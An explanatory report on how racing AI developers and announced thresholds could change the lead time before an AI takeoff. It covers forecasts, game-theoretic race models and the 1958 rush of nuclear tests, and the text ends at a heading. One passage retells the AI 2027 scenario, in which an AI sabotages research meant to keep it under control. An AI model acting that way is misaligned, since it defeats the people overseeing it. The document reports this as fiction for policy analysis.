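# How racing developers and announced thresholds change the lead time before an AI takeoff

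## What lead time is and which choices change it

AI research automation means using AI systems to design, code, run and judge the experiments that improve AI. Some of it is already routine. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on the subject with people from AI companies, government and academia. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), says that the leading companies were using their own best models to help build better ones, often before the public could use those models. If this continues until AI systems do most or all of the research, each new model would help to build the next, and progress might become very fast. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability.

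Governments and companies would like notice before a takeoff. The usual proposal is to define an observable level of AI research automation, called a milestone, and treat reaching it as a warning. Lead time is the calendar time between such a milestone and the rapid acceleration it warns of. (A lead, by contrast, is the number of months by which one developer or country is ahead of another.) A legislature can probably pass a law with eighteen months of lead time, but probably not with six weeks.

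Lead time depends partly on the technology, and a good enough forecaster could work out that part. It also depends on how hard developers push after they reach the milestone, which a public warning may itself change.

### Gap divided by speed

The basic relation is the one for any journey:

lead time = capability gap ÷ speed of progress

The gap is how much better AI has to get between the milestone and the acceleration, and the speed is how fast it improves along the way. Tom Davidson reasoned like this in 2023, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He estimated about a 15% chance that AI would go from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them in less than a year, and about a 60% chance that it would do so in less than five. One of his reasons was that the gap might be small. Human brains have roughly three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a chimpanzee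 perhaps couldn't do even 20% of the tasks, so a model three times larger, which takes about ten times the computation to train, might be enough to close the gap. His other reason was that AI will probably be improving very quickly by the time it can do 20% of the tasks.

Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is 12 units wide and developers cover one unit a month by default, so the lead time is 12 months. If they go 1.5 times as fast, it drops to 8 months. If they go half as fast, it rises to 24. Because lead time is the gap divided by speed, going half a unit a month faster shortens it by only four months, while going half a unit a month slower lengthens it by twelve.

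Those figures assume that the change in speed lasts for the whole distance. A short speedup has a much smaller effect. If developers go 50% faster for three months and then return to their old speed, they cover 4.5 units instead of 3 in those months, which shortens the lead time by six weeks. A three-month halt adds only three months, if everyone resumes at the old speed.

Speed will not stay constant if AI does more and more of the research. In that case one has to add up the time spent on each small step, which makes the lead time an integral. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the general form:

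lead time = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to A₁

Here A is the level of capability, A₀ its value at the milestone, A₁ its value when the acceleration arrives, and f(A) the speed of progress at each level. Consider the invented gap again, but suppose developers cover the first six units at one a month and the last six at three a month. The crossing takes 6 + 2 = 8 months. Halving the speed over the first six units now adds six months, three times as much as the two months added by halving it over the last six.

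The early months may not be the most valuable ones to gain. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, favours slowing down late, because the risk of going too fast is higher then and the AI systems of that stage could do more useful safety work in each month gained.

The speed of takeoff depends mostly on research compute, the computing power a developer spends on experiments, automated researchers and training rather than on customers. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models the growth rate of software efficiency as research effort divided by a difficulty term that rises as the easy ideas run out. In that model, research effort during takeoff depends almost entirely on experiment compute, which is why proposals to slow AI down so often start with cutting it.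 Staff also matter, since people still choose many of the experiments and interpret the results, but the number of researchers matters less as more of their work is automated.

Lead time also depends on how soon a new model is put to work on research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "generation time", a term from population biology, for the time it takes to go once around the loop in which AI improves AI. The paper proves that capability can approach infinity in finite time only if generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If generation time has a fixed minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but developers complete only finitely many loops by any given date. In practice, this minimum matters more than whether capability could approach infinity. If a crossing takes four generations and each takes at least two months, the lead time can't be less than eight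 months. A waiting period, during which a developer may not use a new model to improve future ones, lengthens every generation.

If developers speed up before the milestone, they reach it sooner, but the lead time after it may not change. The milestone also works as a warning only once people accept that it has been reached. AI Futures Project sees a risk that by the time people agree on a milestone, AI will have passed more dangerous ones. In the invented example, three months of argument about whether the milestone is real would use up a quarter of the lead time.

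### Three milestones

Much of the current discussion uses milestones from AI Futures Project's forecasting model, *AI Futures Model* (2025). It defines an Automated Coder as AI that can fully automate the coding work of a leading AI project, replacing its entire coding staff. By August 2026 the group had a more practical test, which was whether the company would rather fire all of its human software engineers than give up AI.

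A Superhuman AI Researcher can fully automate AI research, which makes human researchers obsolete as well. It goes beyond the Automated Coder in what the modellers call research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The time between the two milestones depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves afterwards.

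Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, both within AI research and outside it. In the model, superintelligence comes later, when the gap between the AI and the best humans reaches twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

A lead time therefore means little unless its start and end are both specified. The time from Automated Coder to superintelligence, for example, is longer than the time from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Published estimates differ partly because they cover different intervals.

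### Estimates at full speed

The best-known estimate comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025), a research supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. *Takeoff Forecast* uses almost exactly the division above. It measures each gap in the years human researchers would need to cross it without AI help, and speed as a multiple of human-only progress. Its starting point is a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. A company reaches it when its AI agents do the coding in AI research thirty times as fast as its best engineer and are thirty times as numerous as its researchers.

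They estimated that a superhuman coder would make coding perhaps a hundred times faster but research as a whole only about five times faster, because somebody would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. They guessed that getting from there to AI that matches the best human researchers would take four years of human work, with a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be good enough. With the research speedup rising from 5 to 25 times along the way, their simulation gave a median of about 0.3 years for this stage. They put the two later stages, up to superintelligence, at 19 and 95 years of human work, with the speedup rising to 250 times and then to 2,000 times. The median for the whole period from superhuman coder to superintelligence was about a year.

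The 80% range on that 95-year figure runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, so the one-year median is a considered guess rather than a measurement.

In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* asked how much progress would fit into a fixed time once AI could replace every researcher at a company with thirty equally capable copies, each thinking thirty times as fast. The answer depends on three quantities. The first is the initial speed-up from deploying such a system, which they put between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. The second is the return to further research, r. If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before, and if it is below 1, progress slows down again. They put r between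 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which gave a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate after the initial speed-up. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimated between 6 and 16 factors of ten and acknowledged a fair amount of guesswork.

Their results convert into lead times. For a gap equal to three years of AI progress at recent rates, they gave about a 60% chance of crossing it within a year and about a 40% chance of crossing it within four months. For a gap equal to ten years of progress, the chances fall to about 20% and 10%. By their rough calculation, the *AI 2027* median was near the fast end of their range, with about a 20% chance that the actual takeoff would be faster.

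A December 2025 model put Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians for full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, and it gave fast takeoffs less than even odds. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added to their modeling the time it takes to train a new model before anyone can benefit from better software, which made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. They also compared events so far with the *AI 2027* scenario and found AI progressing at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. That comparison covers the years before full coding automation, so it is weak evidence about the speed of progress afterward.

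| Source of the estimate | From | To | Central figure | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year | 80% range from 3 months to over 70 years |
| Lifland in the AI Futures Project model, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | None given | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years |
| Lifland, interview published August 2026 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 2 years | One chance in five of more than about 10 years |
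| Lifland, same interview | Automated Coder | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 1.25 years | None given |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 1.5 years | None: an illustration |

The interview is episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), recorded some time before its release. In it, Lifland noted that his median dates for the Automated Coder and for Top-Expert-Dominating AI are about three years apart, but his median for the time between them is only 1.25 years, because both forecasts have long tails. Subtracting one published date from another will therefore overstate the lead time. The 1.5 years in the last row is only a convenient round number for a takeoff at full speed. The group offered it "for the sake of example" while explaining how a regulator might set limits on risk.

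The baseline forecasts describe what happens if nobody chooses to slow down. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now state that their forecasts hold only if development goes as fast as technically feasible, and admit that they had not made this clear before. Davidson and Houlden assume no pauses for safety work or legal review. They also hold computing power constant, as did the forecast of April 2025. In reality, computing power would probably keep growing, which would speed up takeoff.

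### Whether an explosion will happen at all

Many researchers doubt that AI progress will accelerate rapidly. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. People at the AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. To explain the disagreement, academics pointed out that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate, and company researchers thought that universities reward scepticism and that academics haven't seen the pace of progress from inside. The sample was small and self-selected (182 people were invited), so the split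 between the two groups is more informative than the exact counts.

The most serious technical objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is that computing power may limit it. Improving AI requires experiments that run on chips, so a million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips may spend most of their time waiting to run them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks this among the strongest arguments against such an explosion. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* narrows the objection to a testable question about whether the most important algorithmic improvements show up in small experiments or only in very large ones. If they show up only in large ones, the speed of progress stays tied to the supply of hardware, and the lead time is longer.

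Another objection is that research is too messy to automate in this way. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 newsletter essay written against *AI 2027*, argued that breakthroughs come from exploring data and following hunches, whereas AI systems are good at trial and error against a narrow score. That argument is now somewhat weaker. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead cite preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers. AI systems may find it harder to form good hunches about problems without checkable answers.

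More data may not settle the dispute soon. At their workshop, Toner and colleagues found no consensus on whether progress would accelerate or level off. They expected the two sides to interpret the same new evidence differently because they assume different things about how AI research works. A year later, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues still saw empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but much less clarity about its effects. If the doubters are right, a milestone could arrive without any acceleration following, in which case the lead time would never end and the warning would have been a false alarm.

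### One milestone, two lead times

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, holds the technology fixed and changes a decision. It tells a single story up to the autumn of 2027. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, comes close to automating all of its coding, and China steals the weights of its leading model (the numbers that make up the trained system), which leaves China only a few months behind. OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder in March 2027. Later that year, its staff find signs that their AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and somebody leaks the evidence to the press. A committee of company and government representatives then votes on whether to keep racing or slow down.

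The story then splits into two endings, with the superhuman coder arriving on the same date in both. In the race ending, the company carries on, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder. In the other ending, the committee slows the work and the company moves to a safer way of building its systems. Lifland described that slowdown on AXRP as two or three months, which would put the lead time nearer to a year.

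The authors chose these lengths. They wrote the race ending first and added the second to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so the extra months are not evidence of what a real slowdown would achieve. Lifland said they tried for some time to write an ending with a longer slowdown but could not make the geopolitics realistic with a rival so close behind. He found even the ending they kept uncomfortably fast.

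The committee's vote makes a difference of two or three months however long the gap turns out to be, and it is the part that people control. The forecast's much wider range, from three months to seven decades, reflects how little anyone knows about the gap.

Choices can change lead time in three ways. Developers may shorten it by hurrying to get work done before rules bind them. Rival companies or states may also treat a published warning as a reason to speed up. Because an acceleration starts wherever somebody first achieves it, the fastest of these rivals sets the lead time for everyone. Slowdowns lengthen it for as long as they hold.

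## A model of racing teams and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It finds that the risk of disaster tends to rise as the teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities, which gives a formal argument that publishing news of AI progress can make a race more dangerous. Many later models of AI races build on this one or challenge it. The model covers how much each team skimps on safety but doesn't include time, so drawing conclusions about lead time from it requires further argument.

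### How the model works

Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

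The parameter μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 2, the ability gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all precautions. If μ is close to zero, the winner depends almost entirely on how much each team cuts corners.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

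### Two teams and three states of knowledge

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 2, and at first neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If both start with full precautions and one cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises by about 5 percentage points (0.1 ÷ 2). But it would have won half the time anyway, and a 10% risk of disaster in those cases loses it the same 5 points. Neither team gains from the cut, so both keep full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. With n teams, each chooses safety s = μ/(en), up to the maximum of 1.

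If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's, the rule becomes s = x/(en − e + 1), which is x/2 in this example. A strong team is fairly careful because it will probably win the prize, while a weak team has less to lose by taking risks because it will probably not win. Averaged over all the possible winners, the risk of disaster is 33%.

In the last case, both teams know both capabilities. The leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by e. With e = 1, its safety level equals its lead. If it were any higher, the other team could overtake it by dropping precautions altogether. The average risk rises to 42%.

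The averages combine two opposite effects. Public information raises the risk when the teams' capabilities are close and lowers it when they are far apart. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and runs a 25% risk. If both teams know everything and the rival's capability is 1.2, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.3, and the risk rises to 70%. If the rival's capability is instead 0.3, the leader takes full precautions and the risk falls to zero. In this example, the increase in risk outweighs the decrease on average.

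The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for other settings:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

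Halving enmity roughly halves the risk in the first example. Going from two teams to five raises the risk, which then depends little on what the teams know. The modellers therefore suggest encouraging groups to merge. But more teams can lower the risk when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 1% with five teams and 3% with two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

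The gap between private and public information widens as ability matters more (as μ rises). With private information, a reckless team wins only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ². With public information, the teams only need to be close in ability, and the chance of that falls more slowly, as 1/μ.

In the fourth row, where cutting corners matters a lot and the teams are only moderately hostile, openness reduces the risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend sharing information in that kind of race and keeping it secret when ability or enmity is high, although they add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

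Total ignorance is always the safest state in the model. In 2013 the modellers thought this state was close to reality, since AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A public milestone would remove much of that ignorance, because every developer would learn roughly how near the goal is and, if the company that reached the milestone was named, who was ahead.

### When publicity calms a race

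In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Their model has two states and a quantity they call decisiveness, m, which sets how reliably a lead in performance turns into victory:

chance that state 1 wins = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here k₁ and k₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety, and e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. If m is 1, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time. If m is 6, the same lead gives it a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives it a 95% chance. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

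When luck matters a lot, cutting corners does little to improve a team's chance of winning, so every team is more careful. The leader's chance of winning also depends less on a small lead, which removes much of the panic between close rivals. For one set of values with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private information when m was below about 6, and more dangerous above it. Public information therefore tends to make a race safer when nobody is sure what will work, and more dangerous when the route is clear and the rivals are close and hostile.

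Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the US government could forecast the remaining time quite well, and it then spent heavily and in secret. The same may happen with AI research automation. A milestone is useful as a warning because it shows that the remaining route is short, so it would probably arrive when publicity is most dangerous. Recursive self-improvement would add to this danger if it lets a small early lead grow into a large one.

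Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. President Eisenhower did not treat speed as a priority for the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States put its own satellite in orbit four months later. Of their examples, this is the closest to a published milestone that shortens the time to the next event. By contrast, most states without nuclear weapons know they are far behind and don't try to race.

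In their missile example, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, apparently hoping that the Americans would give up. The United States rapidly built more missiles instead. By 1961 it had 40, and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. This case fits their classification less neatly because the boast was public, but it belongs under private information because nobody could check the boast. They picked these cases to show how the model works, with about one for each combination of gap and secrecy, so we can't infer from them how often publicity has either effect.

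Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, concluded that a state that is behind will hold off using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that its rivals are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable. In the laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), however, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Players also responded to what their opponent had just done. The game was simplified, so people running an AI company may behave differently.

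### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. If the description is right, asking developers to slow down is close to pointless without enforcement.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when it is right. Their report for the research organisation RAND considers two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either develops at a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less on reducing risk. The first to build AGI gains A and the other gains B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger.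 A country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival comes first with probability x, which is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. If both countries stay at the baseline, each can expect 6. A country that accelerates alone can expect 8 minus c. If c is 1, it gets 7, so it gains by accelerating and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, it gets 5, so each country prefers the baseline as long as the other stays there, which makes the race a coordination game.

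Even in the coordination game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. This follows from the assumption that one accelerating country already creates all the danger and a second adds none, which Abraham and colleagues list among their limitations. If two rushed projects are more dangerous than one, matching a rival's speed is less attractive than it is in their model.

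They also consider a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If the numbers above still apply, c is 1, and the baseline earns 0.25 more per round than accelerating, countries with fixed strategies can sustain mutual restraint only while the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below 20%, so news that AGI is near could end it. With c at 3, nearness instead makes restraint easier, because the danger is nearer too. The effect of a warning therefore depends partly on its content. A warning that convinces both governments only that AGI is close should speed them up, while one that also convinces them that haste is dangerous may slow them down.

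Several writers think the danger is already great enough to make the race a problem of trust. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, the race itself threatens war and loss of control, so a state that puts survival first should prefer mutual restraint. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, also disputes the prisoner's dilemma label and lets readers enter their own probability of doom. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND analysis, finds that adding shared risks that build up over time can also create conditions for cooperation.

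*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) can be used to estimate how much trust a pause would need. In its model, states either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause to maximise safety. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with fairly little technological uncertainty, the formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable if both think losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. A state would have to think it about 8.9 times as bad to pause while the other races. Between those figures, the states could end up either racing or pausing. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the figures to about 0.8 and 2.2, so a milestone that makes superintelligence look more achievable could make a pause harder by reducing that uncertainty. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns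 for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

Public statements by the companies' leaders fit the coordination game better than the prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Saying this carries little risk while nobody expects such a pause to happen.

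### Rivals who can watch and respond

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't react to each other. If they can react, information may help them cooperate.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance until they decide to stop for good, and the danger grows with the leading firm's technology. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point. If detection is slow enough, there are equilibria in which both race forever and disaster is certain. But when firms only partly trust each other to be rational, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. The firms then no longer stop early unless detection becomes faster still.

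*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper by the same economists, comes closest to a theory of lead time because its firms choose their speed. Each firm picks a speed from 0 to 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed g between those limits. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Firms can race at speed 1 or keep pace with safety research at speed g.

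The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that measures how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting joint pacing from an even start on the safety boundary is not an equilibrium. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between these thresholds, both pacing and constant racing are possible.

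In one of their examples, g is 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Pacing would therefore double the previous section's invented lead time from twelve months to twenty-four. The same two firms could end up with either lead time, depending only on what they expect of each other. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, and resumes racing once the rival has caught up, ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. In the model, this small loss is enough to keep the race going.

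Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its newest models for six months and g is 0.5, it can cheat and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. In the middle range of risk, pacing may break down if this delay exceeds some limit, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators follow companies' internal progress. If racing is not dangerous enough, pacing won't last however open the firms are.

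This result seems to contradict the older one because teams use information differently in the two models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team learns how strong its rival is and can respond only by cutting its own precautions. In the newer model, a team learns whether its rival is keeping to the slower pace and can threaten to race if it isn't. A public ranking of companies by research automation shows how strong rivals are. An inspection scheme shows whether they are keeping to the slower pace, and would also show their strength if inspectors published everything they found.

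### From skipped safety to months

The original model applies to lead time only if we assume that precautions take time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by having the chance of safe AGI rise with the time spent on safety research before deployment.

Suppose that precautions a developer could skip take up four of the twelve months between a milestone and the acceleration. In the two-team example, the risk of disaster equals the average share of precautions that the winner skips. The winner skips an average of 33% with private information, saving about 1.3 months, and 42% with public information, saving about 1.7 months. Public information therefore shortens the lead time by about ten days compared with private information, and by about seven weeks compared with no information.

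The four-month figure is invented. Whatever the true figure is, if developers speed up only by skipping precautions, a public warning can't shorten the lead time by more than those precautions would have taken. The added danger from skipping them may well matter more than the lost weeks.

Developers have other ways to hurry, which the model leaves out because it fixes each team's capability in advance. Emery-Xu and colleagues also hold capability fixed, because they argue that such races are usually too short for states to increase their military budgets by much. That argument is weaker for AI, since a company can move chips from serving customers to research without any new budget, and a frightened government might add money and staff. If a warning greatly shortens lead time, it will probably do so in these ways, whose effects *Racing to the Precipice* does not estimate.

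The model's trade-off between safety and speed applies reasonably well to AI development, as does the special danger it finds in close, hostile rivals. Its assumption of a single prize is more doubtful. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such models, objects that several advanced AI systems may coexist. Second place would then be worth something, which has much the same effect as lower enmity. A single prize is more realistic if the first developer to automate its research can pull away from the others.

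The original model assumes that teams compete only once, which fits AI companies badly because they release models repeatedly and watch what their competitors do. Its teams also don't bluff or need to check each other's figures. Real governments would need some form of verification, and Abraham and colleagues point out that a threat to punish cheating works only if somebody can detect the cheating.

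The original model also has no regulator. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a country but is much harder to apply between states. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) adds minimum safety levels to a different game, between the developer of a general-purpose AI and a firm that adapts it to a particular field, and finds that weak rules can backfire. In that game, the rules take effect as soon as the regulator announces them. Real laws usually take effect months or years after they are announced, so the model can't show whether developers would speed up before the deadline.

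## What others did before announced deadlines: nuclear tests, trucks and power plants

Weapons laboratories, trucking companies and power station operators have all had advance notice of restrictions. When people change their behaviour before a restriction takes effect, economists call it an anticipation effect. The laboratories hurried a great deal to act before the deadline, the trucking companies probably hurried, and the power station operators mostly didn't. The reasons for this difference help predict what AI developers would do.

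### When hurrying pays

A developer has reason to hurry if escaping a rule is worth more than hurrying costs. For a rule that would delay each new model, the condition is roughly:

p × d × v > h

Here d is the delay in months, v is the developer's loss per month of delay, and p is the chance that finishing early avoids the delay. That chance depends on whether the rule takes effect and whether the exemption for earlier models holds. The term h is the extra cost of finishing in time, minus what the developer earns by having the model sooner.

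Suppose a new law requires safety reviews that would delay each model by six months, and each month of delay costs the developer $100 million. Models finished before the deadline are exempt, so an exemption that is sure to hold is worth $600 million. The developer's next model would normally be ready two months after the deadline, and each month saved costs a net $150 million in rented chips, overtime and botched experiments. Meeting the deadline therefore costs $300 million, less than the exemption is worth, so the developer hurries. If its lawyers give the exemption only a 40% chance of holding, the expected gain drops to $240 million and hurrying no longer pays.

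At these invented prices, if the exemption is guaranteed, it is worth hurrying any model due up to four months after the deadline. Rushing can therefore bring a model forward by at most four months compared with having no rule. The real limit would probably be lower, since each further month saved tends to cost more than the last.

Competition can raise v, because a developer that has to wait six months may lose its lead to a rival whose model avoids the review. One company's rush can therefore set off another's. But companies that are already racing have probably made all the easy speedups, in which case h is high before any legislator announces anything.

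### Three kinds of rule

The inequality assumes that finishing early earns an exemption, but only some rules grant one. Many rules with a start date exempt whatever already exists, which lawyers call grandfathering. People then hurry to finish before the date, and may keep the exempt things longer than they otherwise would. US clean-air laws of the 1970s set federal limits on sulfur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants but not from old ones. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) recounts that owners kept their old boilers running longer, and emissions fell more slowly than policymakers had hoped. An AI company could likewise keep building on an exempt model for years if updated versions stayed exempt.

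Other rules apply to everything above a certain level, however old it is. Finishing early then brings no lasting exemption, but companies may be tempted to stay just below the level or to underreport. If duties began at a set amount of training computation, a developer might stop at 95% of it, or split one large training run into two and count them separately. If duties began at a milestone in AI research automation, a company could delay admitting that it had reached it, which would use up lead time without speeding up development.

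When a quota is based on past use, companies that used more get a larger quota. Suppose a government announces that it will cap each company's research compute at half of what the company uses next year. A company that runs 1,000 extra chips on research next year can then run 500 more in every year of the cap. The government can remove this incentive by basing the quota on a period that is already over. The Acid Rain Program, an American cap on sulfur dioxide from power plants, based its emission allowances on the fuel each plant had burned from 1985 to 1987. The government didn't propose the program until 1989, so no plant could burn extra coal to earn a larger allowance.

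### Nuclear tests in the autumn of 1958

Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (22 August 1958) offered to stop American nuclear tests for a year from the start of test-ban talks, if the Soviet Union did not resume testing. American negotiators would be ready by 31 October, so the weapons laboratories had 70 days left to test.

Six days later Eisenhower approved an accelerated series of tests in Nevada, to be over before the pause began. According to the official history, *Operation Hardtack II* (Ponton, Rohrer and colleagues, 1982), the original plan had 14 explosions: six weapons tests and eight safety experiments, which checked that an accident would not set off a nuclear explosion. The plan grew to 32 and then to 38. The laboratories fired 37 in 49 days, eight in September and 29 in October, including seven in the last two days. The 38th, a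 bomb hanging from a balloon, was due to go off on 31 October but was not fired, because the blast would have badly damaged a nearby town. The crew lowered and disarmed it only after midnight.

The laboratories could move this fast because they already had a working test site and experienced staff, who had finished a series of 35 tests in the Pacific on 18 August. The rush forced other federal agencies to drop most of the experiments they had hoped to attach to the explosions. But the laboratories would keep the results of any test they completed, whatever was agreed later.

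The growth of the plan from 14 explosions to 38 is the best measure of the rush, although some of that growth might have happened anyway. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) counts 77 American tests in 1958, more than in the three previous record years combined, and attributes this partly to the expected moratorium and partly to the arms race. The exact date probably mattered too. Under the State Department's *Draft Presidential Statement*, the pause would have begun on 1 October. The laboratories fired 29 of their 37 shots after that date, though with an earlier deadline they would surely have fired more in September.

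The Soviet Union also tested heavily, setting off about 19 explosions between 30 September and 25 October and two more in early November, after the talks had opened. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (7 November 1958), Eisenhower complained that the United States had stopped on time even though its own test series was unfinished.

The Soviet motive is less clear than the American one. The Soviet government had announced its own suspension of testing that spring, just after a series of what Eisenhower's *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (8 April 1958) called "unprecedented intensity". It had kept the option of resuming if the United States went ahead with its planned tests, and the United States did. The autumn series may therefore have been a reply to American testing as much as an attempt to beat the deadline.

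The American pause, meant to last a year, continued until 1961. Nuclear Weapon Archive lists 16 Soviet tests in 1957, 34 in 1958, none in 1959 or 1960, and 59 in 1961. Because the Soviets tested so heavily before and after the pause, they averaged 23 tests a year from 1958 to 1961, well above the 1957 figure. Without a pause, though, the pace might have risen even more.

### Truck buyers before the 2007 engine standards

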